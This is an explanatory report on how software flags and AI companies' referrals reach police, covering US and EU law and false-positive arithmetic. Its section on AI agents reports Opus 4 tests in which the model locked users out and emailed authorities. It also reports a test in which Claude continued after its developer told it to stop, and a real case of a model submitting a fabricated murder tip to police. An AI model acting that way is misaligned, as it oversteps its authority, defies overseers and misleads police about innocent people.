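# AI-Generated Tips to the Police: Evidence Rules, Disclosure, Audit and Challenge

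## What police may do before they have grounds for suspicion

AI-generated tips are reports to police that start with software instead of a witness. A program scans messages, images, chatbot conversations, license plates or camera footage and flags a person or vehicle, and a company or agency passes the information to officers. In the United States, what officers may do next depends largely on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures and allows warrants only "upon probable cause, supported by Oath or affirmation" (quoted in Bomboy, 2026, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*). The amendment does not mention watching people, which causes much of the difficulty with machine-made tips.

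### From flag to evidence

The following case is invented. In one month Anna Hale makes three trips between two cities 300 miles apart, each time turning back within hours. Roadside cameras record her plate, and software that looks for unusual routes marks her car. An analyst at a federal agency sees the mark and texts a county deputy the plate number, the car's color and the highway it is on. The deputy finds the car and follows it for six miles, until Hale changes lanes without signaling. He pulls her over, asks about her trip while he writes a warning, and asks whether he may look in the trunk. She says yes, and he finds two kilograms of cocaine. His report begins with the lane change, and so does the prosecutor's file. The judge who later hears the case learns about the lane change, the consent and the drugs, but nobody in court mentions the cameras.

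*Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) describes one real counterpart to this case, a US Border Patrol program in which an algorithm picks out vehicles by their origin, destination and route. Agents may then alert local police, who stop the driver for speeding, failing to signal or having a dangling air freshener.

This report distinguishes between a flag, a tip, a lead and evidence. The software's mark on Hale's car is a flag, which has no effect until someone acts on it. The analyst's text message is a tip, because it tells police where to look. Once the deputy decides to go and find the car, he has a lead, a line of inquiry that may produce nothing. Evidence is what a court may consider when deciding a disputed fact. In this case, it is the cocaine, the dashboard video and the deputy's testimony. The same information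 can move from one category to another. If the prosecutor had used the camera records to prove that Hale made the three trips, those records would have been evidence, and her lawyer could have challenged them.

Hale's car drew one kind of flag among several:

- Online platforms compare the digital fingerprints of uploaded files with those of known illegal files, and report a hash match to the CyberTipline, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation.
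- Classifiers, models that estimate how likely new material is to belong to a category such as a threat of violence, mark posts and images that match no known file.
- Chatbot companies run classifiers over conversations, and may then make a referral, sending a user's data to police without an order to do so.
- Plate readers alert officers when a passing plate is on a wanted list, for example of stolen cars.
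- Travel-pattern software, the kind in Hale's case, marks a car that is on no list because its recorded movements look suspicious.
- Camera software marks a face that resembles one in a police database, or an object that resembles a gun.

### The ladder of thresholds

American law lets officers do more to a person as their reasons get better.

| Threshold | What it means | What it permits | Who checks it |
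|---|---|---|---|
| No suspicion | No grounds at all | Watching, following, asking questions, searching with consent | Usually nobody outside the police |
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific grounds that the officer can put into words | A brief stop, and a pat-down if the officer reasonably believes the person is armed | A judge afterwards, if the person challenges it in court |
| Probable cause | A fair probability of crime or of finding evidence | An arrest or a search warrant | A judge beforehand for a warrant, otherwise a judge afterwards |
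| Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Evidence that leaves no reasonable doubt of guilt | A conviction at trial | A jury, or a judge sitting without one |

The reasonable-suspicion standard comes from the Supreme Court's *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). In October 1963 Martin McFadden, a Cleveland detective who had been a policeman for 39 years, noticed two men on a street corner. He could not say precisely what had drawn his attention, but testified that they "didn't look right to me at the time". He watched from a store entrance 300 to 400 feet away for about ten minutes while the men took turns walking past the same store window and looking in, roughly a dozen times in all. Suspecting that they were planning a robbery, he followed them and asked their names. After they mumbled a reply, he patted down the coat of one of them, John Terry, and felt a pistol.

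The Court upheld the pat-down by eight votes to one. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that an officer must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts", not just a "hunch", and that a judge must at some point be able to test those facts against an objective standard. Oregon State University's *Exceptions to the Warrants Rule* reprints the passage. Justice William Douglas dissented because the ruling gave police officers more power than a magistrate, who could authorize a search only on probable cause.

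In Terry v. Ohio, Detective McFadden watched two men and saw signs that they might be planning a robbery. Those observations justified the pat-down, so the Court did not need to ask why he had first picked out these men. Chief Justice Warren even remarked that it would have been poor police work for an officer of McFadden's experience not to investigate further.

In *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court likened a traffic stop to the stop in *Terry*. A traffic stop may last only as long as the officer needs to deal with the violation, and an officer who prolongs it for a drug-sniffing dog needs separate grounds. The deputy who stopped Hale stayed within that limit. He asked his questions while he wrote the warning, and he opened the trunk because she agreed. Voluntary consent makes a search lawful without any suspicion, so no one had to give a reason for suspecting drugs at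 any point between the flag and the discovery of the cocaine.

### The bottom rung

Without any grounds for suspicion, officers may watch a house from the street, follow a car on public roads, run its plate through registration and wanted-vehicle records, and read posts that anyone can see. They may also walk up to a front door, knock and ask questions, which the Supreme Court described in *Florida v. Jardines* (2013) as no more than any private citizen might do. The person who answers may decline to talk. The Fourth Amendment generally does not require suspicion for these acts, because none of them restrains anyone's freedom to leave or intrudes on what courts call a reasonable expectation of privacy. State or department rules may be stricter.

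New technology has made it harder to tell what police may do without grounds for suspicion. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain days or months of a phone's location records from its carrier. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), it extended the rule to about two hours of location data held by Google, as NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains. The government had argued that obtaining data for so short a period should not count as a search, but Justice Elena Kagan's majority saw no precedent for applying the Fourth Amendment only once police go too far.

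Courts now disagree about whether the same reasoning covers a car's past movements. Flock Safety, which supplies plate readers to police, has a network of over 120,000 cameras, according to R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026). In May 2026 a Tulsa County deputy, Freddie Alaniz, began following an SUV driven by Melisa Kyle and looked up its plate in Flock's database. He knew only that the plate was Californian, but he entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons, according to Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026). The database returned a month of records, with more than fifty sightings across several states. Alaniz stopped Kyle, ostensibly for changing lanes without signaling, according to Bot Mutiny's *Federal Judge Rules a Deputy's Warrantless Flock Search Was Unconstitutional* (2026),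 and a search of the car turned up 91 pounds of methamphetamine.

On October 1 a federal judge in Oklahoma, Sara Hill, ruled that the warrantless look-up had violated the Fourth Amendment, and excluded the drugs from evidence. She cited *Chatrie* repeatedly and broke with a consistent line of rulings in favor of police (Smalley 2026, *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence*). In November Judge Bill Lewis, in Alabama, refused to follow her, saying that a plate reader gives only "a snapshot of the suspect’s location at a discrete time" (quoted in Sanders 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). A federal judge in California had taken a similar view in September, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *United States v. Porter* that the use of a plate reader in that case was not a search.

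The main question is whether fifty snapshots amount to tracking. Hill thought a month of them did, while Lewis declined to speculate about what the network might become. In *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, Tokson (2026) reads the recent cases as a turn against the police, but the California and Alabama judges both ruled after *Chatrie*, so *Chatrie* has not settled the question.

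Even Hill's ruling leaves largely intact what police may do before they have grounds for suspicion. She remarked that Alaniz had followed the SUV for no apparent reason except its plate, but she found the constitutional violation in the look-up. These disputes also concern officers who looked up one car in a database, whereas Hale's deputy ran no search himself. Software had already searched everybody's records, and he received the result in a text message.

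### How a judge comes to review a stop

Defendants usually challenge police conduct in a criminal court through a suppression motion, which asks the judge to exclude evidence because police obtained it through an unconstitutional search or seizure. The judge generally holds a hearing before trial, where the officer testifies and the defense cross-examines. If the defense wins, the prosecution may have little evidence left. Kyle won such a motion, but Terry lost his and the revolver went into evidence. There are also exceptions that allow evidence in despite a constitutional violation. In Okello Chatrie's case, the trial judge accepted his Fourth Amendment argument but refused to exclude the data because police had acted in good faith.

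Chatrie then pleaded guilty, as most convicted defendants in the United States do. In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), the Supreme Court said that guilty pleas accounted for 97 percent of federal convictions and 94 percent of state convictions. Some of those defendants had already lost a suppression motion, as Chatrie had, so the figures overstate how many never file one. Still, defendants have reasons not to file. A prosecutor may offer a lighter charge that lapses if the defense litigates, and a defendant in jail may get home sooner by pleading. An unconditional plea also generally gives up the chance to challenge the search on appeal. Most importantly, a motion needs a ground, and Hale's lawyer may struggle to find one because the lane change on the video was real and her client is recorded saying yes.

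A search that finds nothing produces no evidence to exclude. Warren conceded in *Terry* that the exclusionary rule "is powerless to deter" violations where police have no interest in prosecuting.

### The argument that attention is unregulated

Courts review searches, seizures and the evidence that prosecutors offer, but choosing whom to watch falls outside all three. A flag works by changing whom officers watch, so it can determine who ends up in court without any court examining the flag.

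The conclusion usually holds, but a judge will look at a tip if the prosecution relies on it to justify a stop, and Hill looked at the camera records because she held that obtaining them was a search. The prosecution does not need to rely on the tip if a traffic violation justifies the stop, because the officer's real motive does not matter under current law. NC Criminal Law's *Shhhh! Whisper Stops and U.S. v. Bowman* describes a 2018 appeal in which the government agreed that a federal drug agency's tip should play no part in the legal analysis. At oral argument, the judges pointed out that the trooper would probably never have followed the car without the tip.

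Defenders of the present law can reasonably reply that police have always acted on hunches and anonymous calls, and have to, because an officer who needed grounds before looking would never acquire any. McFadden could not explain why he first looked at the men, but he was right to suspect they had guns. One former Border Patrol official told Tau and Burke that the agency's software was a more sophisticated version of what agents used to do in the field, which was to develop a hunch about a vehicle, find a legal basis such as speeding, and pull the driver over. On this view, courts should require grounds once the state actually interferes with someone, and a driver whom an officer merely follows has lost very little.

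That is persuasive for McFadden but less so for Hale's deputy. McFadden watched for ten minutes and gathered facts about the crime he suspected. The deputy followed Hale's car for six miles and saw a lane change, which had nothing to do with drugs and which most drivers would eventually have made. Unlike the hunch in *Terry*, the flag on Hale's car did not have to pass a test before it could harm someone.

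Automation also removes a limit that the reply relies on. McFadden could watch only one corner at a time. Justice Samuel Alito observed in *United States v. Jones* (2012), a case about a GPS tracker, that before computers the main protection against long surveillance was that it was difficult and costly, so police rarely did it. Software can assess every car that passes a camera, at almost no extra cost per car. *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police* (Stanley, 2025) describes this as a move from investigating suspicion to generating it. Scale and cost seem to be the most important changes, because a weak hunch matters much more when it is applied to every driver in a state than when it is applied to two men.

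A machine's mistake can also last longer than an officer's. In The Drive's *How Flock cameras wrongly tracked me for days over stolen plates* (2026), a driver describes being stopped by police in a Range Rover from the manufacturer's press fleet after a false stolen-plate alert. Other cars in the fleet had plates with the same structure, and an officer told him that the system was tracking four of them around Minnesota that week. The alerts would continue until the Los Angeles police corrected their original report. Paper warrants could also be wrong for years, but they did not alert every participating department each time a car drove past.

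Officers may trust a computer's output more than a stranger's phone call. In October 2025 the driver of a black Dodge Durango killed three people on a Florida highway and fled. Investigators searched Flock's network, found a black Durango nearby, and charged its registered owner, Lindsey Isaacs, with eight felonies. She spent 13 days in jail before a second team noticed that her car was undamaged. The R Street Institute blames the investigators rather than the cameras, because the investigators trusted the computer over their own common sense. That seems right, but it is also worrying, because they relied on a plausible match instead of inspecting the car, which anyone could have done.

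The last difference is whether the source can be questioned. Terry's lawyer could ask McFadden what he had seen and how far away he had stood. An anonymous caller can't be questioned either, so the contrast with older tips is narrower than it first appears. To test a travel-pattern flag, a lawyer would need its rules, its error record and someone able to explain both. Stanley notes that Flock, as a private company outside open-records laws, has disclosed neither how its algorithms work nor how often they err. Hale's lawyer has no reason to ask for this information, because the file begins at the lane change.

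## How platform and chatbot flags reach the police

American law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material that they learn of on their services. They may also report threats of violence that they find in customers' chatbot conversations, but no federal law requires it, and each company sets its own test for when to contact the police. After a report of abuse material, officers normally need a warrant before they can search anyone's home. When a chatbot company reports a threat, officers may already have a name and address and can go directly to the person's home.

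### Reports of child sexual abuse material

Suppose a man in Ohio uploads an abuse image to his cloud storage account. A report about him typically goes through six steps:

1. The company's software compares the file's hash, its digital fingerprint, with those of known abuse images. Some hashes match only an identical file. Others, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also match a copy that someone has resized or compressed. If nothing matches, a classifier may still mark the image as likely abuse material.
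2. An employee may open the file to check it. The law does not require this, and companies send some reports without it.
3. The company sends a report to the CyberTipline, which a nonprofit, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), runs. The report may contain the file, the account name, an email address and the IP address, a number that identifies the internet connection the man used.
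4. NCMEC works out a probable location and makes the report available to police. In the United States it usually goes to one of 61 Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, regional teams of federal, state and local investigators.
5. A detective sends the internet provider a subpoena, a demand for records that does not require probable cause. The provider returns the subscriber's name and address.
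6. The detective asks a judge for a warrant to search the account and the home. Officers seize the man's phone and computer, and what they find there often becomes the main evidence.

The judge who signs that warrant has read a sworn account of the flag and found probable cause. Anna Hale, the driver in the invented case above, got no such review. The second step also matters in court, because officers may need a warrant just to open a file that nobody at the company has looked at, as a later section explains.

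Under a federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 2258A, a provider that has "actual knowledge" of facts that point to one of the listed crimes must report them as soon as reasonably possible. The provider largely decides what goes into the report. It may also report that someone may be planning such a crime, but it does not have to. The statute expressly does not require providers to monitor users or to search, screen or scan for abuse material.

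A company that doesn't scan its service will have little to report. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 2,000 companies have registered to send reports, but just over 300 sent any in 2025, and five of those sent more than three quarters of the total. By the end of the year, 78 companies had chosen to use NCMEC's list of over 12 million hashes, each from a file that its analysts have reviewed at least three times. Keeping scanning voluntary helps prosecutors, because if the government required it, courts might treat the companies as government agents and apply the Fourth Amendment to what they find.

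Events in Europe suggest that reports depend heavily on voluntary scanning. EU privacy rules restrict such scanning, and a temporary exemption for it lapsed on April 3, 2026. When the restriction first took effect, in December 2020, CyberTipline reports for EU countries fell by about 58 percent until the exemption came in, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. Presumably the abuse itself did not fall nearly as much.

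The REPORT Act, which President Biden signed on May 7, 2024, widened the American duty to report. Companies must now also report child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children, both of which were previously optional to report. They must preserve the contents of a report for a year instead of 90 days, which gives detectives longer to request them. For the largest companies, the maximum fine rose from $150,000 to $850,000 for a first willful failure to report, and from $300,000 to $1 million for later ones.

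Reports of enticement rose 158 percent in 2025, to 1.4 million, and reports of child sex trafficking rose 323 percent. NCMEC links both increases to the act and considers the trafficking figures a more realistic picture of a crime that companies used to leave unreported. That is plausible, but it also means that nobody can tell from these numbers whether the crimes themselves increased.

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, about 170,000 from members of the public and the rest from companies. The total fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because of a new way of bundling reports about viral content, as the advocacy group Fight the New Drug notes. The number of reports is a poor guide to the number of suspects. Only 48 percent of the images and 28 percent of the videos that companies sent in 2025 were unique.

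About 77 percent of the reports concerned uploads by users outside the United States. NCMEC could assign 1.9 million to a particular US state, or about 31,000 a year for each task force if divided equally. No team of detectives could investigate that many, so most of the practical decisions are made when the reports are sorted. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 urgent reports in 2025. It classed over 18.8 million as containing enough for police to act on and over 4.5 million as informational. Those figures add up to more than the year's total, so NCMEC apparently counts some reports more than once.

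AI companies also send reports by this route. Reports involving generative AI rose from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, but 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon's AI division and contained nothing that police could act on. Those reports concerned suspected abuse images in Amazon's training data, so there was no user to identify. Over 30,000 other reports concerned users who had tried to generate abuse images by uploading a file and typing a prompt.

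### The emergency exception for threats

A company that finds a threat of violence contacts the FBI or a local police department directly, because there is no equivalent of the CyberTipline for such threats. The main federal law on these disclosures, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, generally forbids companies that carry or store people's messages from revealing them. Under an exception in Section 2702(b)(8), a provider may give messages to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. A parallel exception covers names, addresses and other account records. The provider doesn't need a warrant, a police request or anyone's prior approval.

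Congress wrote the act with email and data storage in mind, and it is unclear whether the act covers chatbot conversations. A chatbot company stores and processes its customers' messages by computer, so it resembles the "remote computing service" that the act regulates. However, the act protects data that a company holds solely to provide storage or processing, and a company that may use the chats to train its models also holds them for another purpose.

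It is also unclear whether OpenAI counts as the recipient of what a person types to ChatGPT. An email provider carries messages to somebody else, but a ChatGPT user is arguably writing to OpenAI itself. The act lets the intended recipient of a message consent to its disclosure, so if OpenAI is the recipient, it can disclose the message without an emergency. No appellate court appears to have settled either point.

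Whether the act applies makes little difference in a real emergency, because the company could disclose the messages either way. It matters when a threat is doubtful or several days old. If the act applies, the company must believe in good faith that there is an emergency or qualify for another exception, and users can sue if it discloses their messages unlawfully. Otherwise, the company is limited mostly by its own policies.

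Those policies differ. OpenAI's (2026) rules for government requests, in force since January 2026, closely follow the wording of the statute. They require a warrant before the company gives American police the content of conversations, unless it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has a broader privacy policy. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that it permits disclosures Anthropic considers reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm "to any person or to property". A threat to set fire to an empty warehouse might therefore satisfy Anthropic's policy without being an emergency under section 2702(b)(8).

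OpenAI promises to notify users before giving their data to a government that demands it, unless the law forbids notice or notice would be dangerous or counterproductive. The promise does not cover referrals that the company makes on its own initiative. A user may therefore not learn of such a referral until officers arrive, and may never learn of it if they decide not to come.

### The account OpenAI did not report

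In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged the account of a ChatGPT user in Canada. The company's vice president of global policy described what followed in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI (O'Leary, 2026). Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", the threshold at the time. On February 10, 2026 the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

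After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI found a second ChatGPT account that its system for catching banned users had missed, and gave it to the police. OpenAI had earlier banned the shooter without making a referral, which apparently left the shooter free to keep using ChatGPT through the other account.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. Reviewers can now refer a user even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and specialists in mental health and behavior help with difficult cases. O'Leary added that the company would have referred the banned account under these criteria. OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police and to reassess its automated thresholds periodically.

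The looser criteria may predate the attack. In a letter written sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary dated the work on them to "several months ago." If they were in use by February, they made no difference in this case, because reviewers had closed it the previous June under stricter criteria. To catch such a user, a company would have to review its old decisions again whenever it changed its threshold, and O'Leary's list of commitments does not include this.

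Tumbler Ridge is strong evidence against the old threshold, but nobody can know what Canadian police would have done with a referral eight months before the attack. The letter also leaves out how many other accounts OpenAI banned for violent content without an attack following, so it is hard to tell how unusual this user looked in June 2025.

### The users Anthropic did report

Anthropic referred several Claude users to police in 2026. At 5:10 a.m. on September 26, a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, wrote that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office. The following night, she wrote that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report that Constantin describes, Anthropic's software, which looks for key phrases and potentially threatening content, flagged the messages, and a human review team read them and reported them to law enforcement. Deputies arrested the woman at home. The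 sheriff said she later told deputies that she used AI like a "diary".

Court records list a felony charge dated September 30 under a Florida law against written threats of mass shootings and terrorism. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, describes it as a second-degree felony, which carries up to 15 years in prison. The court set her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant answers the charge, for November 2. No outcome appears to be public yet.

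The Florida law covers threats sent in a way that another person may see them. Someone who treats a chatbot as a diary could argue that she was not writing to anyone. But Anthropic's reviewers did read the messages, so a court may have to decide whether a company's monitoring can turn a private outburst into a criminal threat. If the case goes ahead, the flag will probably come before a judge, because the messages are the alleged crime and the prosecution cannot leave them out as it left out the cameras in Hale's case.

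No such review took place in San Francisco. One Friday afternoon in August, a Claude user claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), which relies on reporting by the San Francisco Standard, says the company banned the account and notified the city's police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The man told the newspaper that he had been joking. As of September 4, police had not arrested or charged him.

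Anthropic made at least nine reports to San Francisco police in 2026 about threats to its staff, and five stemmed from conversations with Claude or the company's customer service, according to Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). In all five, Anthropic gave police identifying information about the user, even where its security staff doubted the threat. On July 29, for instance, a user threatened to bring explosives to the office that afternoon. Anthropic filed its report the next day, and the analyst who spoke to police did not find the threat credible because no attack had occurred. In a case involving an AR-15, the employee who dealt with police was not worried for his safety but wanted the incident documented.

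Some of the people reported think Anthropic was right to report them. One, an Oklahoma man, told the Standard that the company "did what it was supposed to do". He had written, in an argument over a refund, that he would come to the office with his pistol. An Anthropic security employee ran a background check, found a history of violent crime and judged the threat credible, although the company has no office in Oklahoma.

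A referral can also cross borders. On November 24 a man in Namyangju, near Seoul, grew angry at Claude's answers and threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. *Korean police visit man's home after bomb threats made on Claude* (Moon, 2026) reports that Anthropic alerted the FBI, which asked South Korea's police for help. The police traced his IP address and went to his apartment on December 2 to look for explosives, with a tactical unit on standby. They found none, concluded there was no danger and ended the investigation on the spot, but they are still reviewing whether a threat typed to a chatbot can be a crime.

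The dates are hard to reconcile with an emergency that requires disclosure without delay. Anthropic took from Friday to Tuesday to report the man with the rifle, and in July it was a day late in reporting a threat for "this afternoon". In the Korean case it reported at once, but officers did not reach the apartment until eight days after the threat. Late reports can still be useful, because a person who lets a deadline pass may still be dangerous, but they look more like ordinary crime reports than the emergency disclosures that section 2702(b)(8) allows.

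Of these seven referrals from chats, six concerned threats to Anthropic's own staff or offices. The fear behind them is reasonable. Brinsa mentions a man whom guards stopped in the company's lobby in August after he said that an executive would be killed. But a company that assesses threats against itself both supplies the evidence and decides how much weight to give it, so it can hardly be impartial. The investigative reporter Daniel Boguslaw, a critic of the company's security work, quotes Anthropic as saying that it tracks "concerning behavior over time" through what it calls a person-of-interest process.

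Boguslaw also notes that in the AR-15 case, Anthropic named the user but refused to show police his messages, citing internal policy. American law generally protects the content of messages more strongly than the name on an account, so the refusal makes some sense. The result was still odd, because police received the man's identity and the company's description of what he had said, but not the messages, which would have helped them judge whether he meant it.

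### Where the threshold should lie

The argument for a low threshold is that missing an attack that kills people is a much worse mistake than sending police on a needless and unpleasant visit. The company also knows much less than the police do. It sees only a conversation, while officers may be able to find out whether the user owns a gun, has a record of violence or has alarmed the neighbors. On this view, reviewers should pass on anything that might be serious and let the police decide whether the threat is credible.

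A police visit can be more serious than that argument implies. The Korean man faced a search of his home with a tactical unit in reserve, and the Florida woman faces a felony charge. An armed visit to someone in a mental health crisis can go badly wrong. Frequent referrals may also discourage people from telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including people it might have calmed down or directed to help. Nobody seems to have measured how large that effect is.

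False reports are another risk. When OpenAI announced its referral practice in 2025, Futurism asked how the company would guard against swatting, which means faking an emergency to send armed police to a victim's address. A swatter could open an account in somebody else's name and type threats into it. The automated system and the reviewers would correctly flag the messages as alarming, but the police would visit the wrong person.

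After Tumbler Ridge, a company that fails to refer a future attacker to the police can expect public anger and lawsuits, while one that refers a man who was joking loses at most a customer. Companies therefore have a commercial incentive to lower the threshold for referral, whether or not that is better for the public.

The known cases also suggest that the most obvious test, how specific a user's words are, works badly. OpenAI's reviewers looked for planning in the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account and did not find it. The San Francisco user named a weapon and a target, and the Florida woman mentioned a target and a new gun. A reviewer who ranked the three by specificity would probably have put the shooter last. Three cases prove little, and nobody outside the Florida investigation knows what that woman intended, but the cases support OpenAI's decision to stop requiring a stated target, means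 and timing.

Flexible criteria depend on the judgment of the people who apply them, and outsiders know little about how companies do so. Brinsa complains that Anthropic's published policies explain what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly, by what threshold, or what happens to conversations that fall short. This seems to be the strongest criticism of current practice. Brinsa does not argue that Anthropic should have kept quiet in either the San Francisco or the Florida case. A low threshold is much easier to defend when a trained reviewer has read the whole conversation and sends police the relevant part than when an analyst who does not believe the threat passes on a customer's name to have the incident on file. The next section sets out the arithmetic for how many innocent people a given threshold would catch.

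### The European duty to report threats to life

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied generally since February 2024, requires hosting services (companies that store information at a user's request) to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety. Under Article 18, when a company becomes aware of information that makes it suspect such a crime has happened, is happening or is likely to happen, it must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the country concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. If it cannot tell which country that is, it must inform the authorities in the country where it is legally based, or Europol, the EU's police agency.

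| | 18 U.S.C. 2258A | 18 U.S.C. 2702(b)(8) | Digital Services Act, Article 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Child sexual abuse material, enticement and trafficking | Danger of death or serious physical injury | Crimes that threaten life or safety |
| Company's position | Must report | May disclose | Must report |
| Trigger | Actual knowledge of the facts | Good-faith belief in an emergency | Suspicion |
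| Recipient | NCMEC | A government body | Police or judicial authorities |
| Duty to search | None | None | None |

Article 18 sets a lower bar than credible and imminent planning, because it requires only suspicion and the danger need not be imminent. If the Tumbler Ridge shooter had lived in France, OpenAI might have had to report the account in June 2025, provided its reviewers suspected a crime was likely. It is less certain whether the article covers chatbots. A service that saves a user's conversations stores information at the user's request, but the drafters mainly had social networks, marketplaces and cloud storage in mind.

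A legal duty stops companies from reporting only threats to their own staff, but it may also encourage them to report too much. A company that ignores its obligations under the act risks a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, while the article sets no penalty for reporting a mistaken suspicion. As in the United States, the duty falls on companies that look for signs of crime. The act forbids governments to impose a general obligation to monitor users and, according to its preamble, gives companies no legal basis for profiling them in search of crimes.

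### When an AI agent sends the tip

In every referral described so far, a person decided to contact the police. An AI agent, a system that can send email, fill in forms and use websites by itself, may contact them without anyone deciding that it should. Anthropic described this possibility in May 2025 in its system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports how the model behaved in tests. Testers wanted to see how far the model would go, so they gave it control of a computer, told it to take initiative and let it discover serious but fictional wrongdoing by its users. It often took drastic steps, such as locking the users out of their systems and emailing journalists and law enforcement.

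A more recent experiment cast Claude's developer, Anthropic, as the wrongdoer. In the scenario, the company was about to launch a new model that seemed to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the problem, and a simulated Amodei reviewed the evidence and told Claude to stop. Claude carried on and helped a fictional employee blow the whistle, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported in July. Artificial scenarios like this cannot establish how often an agent would do the same in ordinary work, but the lead researcher said the results exposed serious gaps in control and accountability.

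On July 18, 2026, an AI agent sent a false tip to the police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic was having a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of the pages belonged to a site where the public can send Philadelphia police information about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's form without giving a name or contact details. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) quotes its message: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area."

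Philadelphia police software marked a fake murder tip from an Anthropic AI model as spam, and the tip never reached the unit that vets such information. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the department on October 7, a delay the department called unacceptable, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company grouped several kinds of misconduct by its models, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites, and judged their effects minimal. It has since switched off live internet access in its internal tests. White House officials responded that AI companies must notify anyone affected by such incidents.

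The message had little effect because a spam filter happened to catch it. Otherwise, a detective might have wasted a day on it or looked again at an innocent man who fitted the description. The model in Philadelphia made up a witness, which is a different error from a classifier misreading a joke that a user actually wrote.

Police judge a tip partly by its source, and they can usually seek charges against an informant who knowingly lies. A model cannot face charges, and no Anthropic employee had knowingly lied, because nobody there knew of the false tip for ten weeks. If an AI agent working for a customer writes to the police from the customer's email account, officers will assume the customer sent the message, even if the customer has never seen it.

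The most workable approach is probably to treat whoever runs the agent as the tipster, because that person or company chose its tools and can keep a record of what it did. In Philadelphia this would be Anthropic, which was able to reconstruct the event once it looked. This approach works less well for cases like the Opus 4 tests, where the agent informed on the people it was working for. Holding a user responsible for an accusation against himself would make little sense, so the developer, which trained the model, seems the better candidate. In either case, officers would first need to know that an agent had written to them, and the message in Philadelphia read as if it came from an anonymous neighbor.

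## How often flags are wrong

When software searches for a rare crime among millions of people, most of its flags will usually be wrong, even if it rarely misjudges anyone. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. The false positive rate is the share of innocent people the system flags, and the miss rate is the share of real cases it fails to flag. People easily confuse precision with the false positive rate. A company could truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 0.1 percent for a system whose flags are wrong 99.9 percent of the time.

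### The arithmetic of rare crimes

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and 100 of them are planning an act of violence. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.) A classifier catches 90 percent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It flags 90 planners and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in 1,100 is correct.

The general formula is:

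precision = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, the share of users who are planning violence, c is the share of those planners that the classifier catches, and f is the false positive rate. In the example, b is one in a million, which makes the result tiny whatever the value of c. If one user in a hundred were planning violence, the same classifier would flag 900,000 planners and 99,000 other people, a precision of about 90 percent. With only 100 planners, it would have to wrongly flag no more than 90 of the 100 million users to reach a precision of 50 percent.

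Companies therefore have employees read the flagged conversations before anyone calls the police. Strict reviewers might report 90 percent of the planners and 1 percent of the innocent people, while more lenient reviewers might report 98 percent and 5 percent.

| | Classifier alone | With strict review | With loose review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners found | 90 | 81 | 88 |
| Innocent people flagged or reported | About 100,000 | About 1,000 | About 5,000 |
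| Precision | 0.09% | 7.5% | 1.7% |
| Planners missed | 10 | 19 | 12 |

The strict reviewers report about 12 innocent people to police for each planner. The loose reviewers find seven more planners but report about 4,000 more innocent people, which is more than 550 for each additional planner.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on what police do with a tip. If an officer reads the conversation, checks a few records and closes the file, a chance to stop seven attacks may justify 4,000 closed files. 4,000 visits by armed officers would be much harder to justify. The police may also fail to stop the seven attacks, because with nearly five times as many tips they have about a fifth of the time for each.

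The example probably overstates how accurate the reviewers would be. They would read about 1,100 conversations for every real planner, and people who almost never find what they are looking for tend to stop expecting it. The innocent conversations they read would also be those that most resemble real threats, such as violent fiction and angry jokes. If the classifier runs every month and misjudges different people each time, the total number of people wrongly flagged keeps growing.

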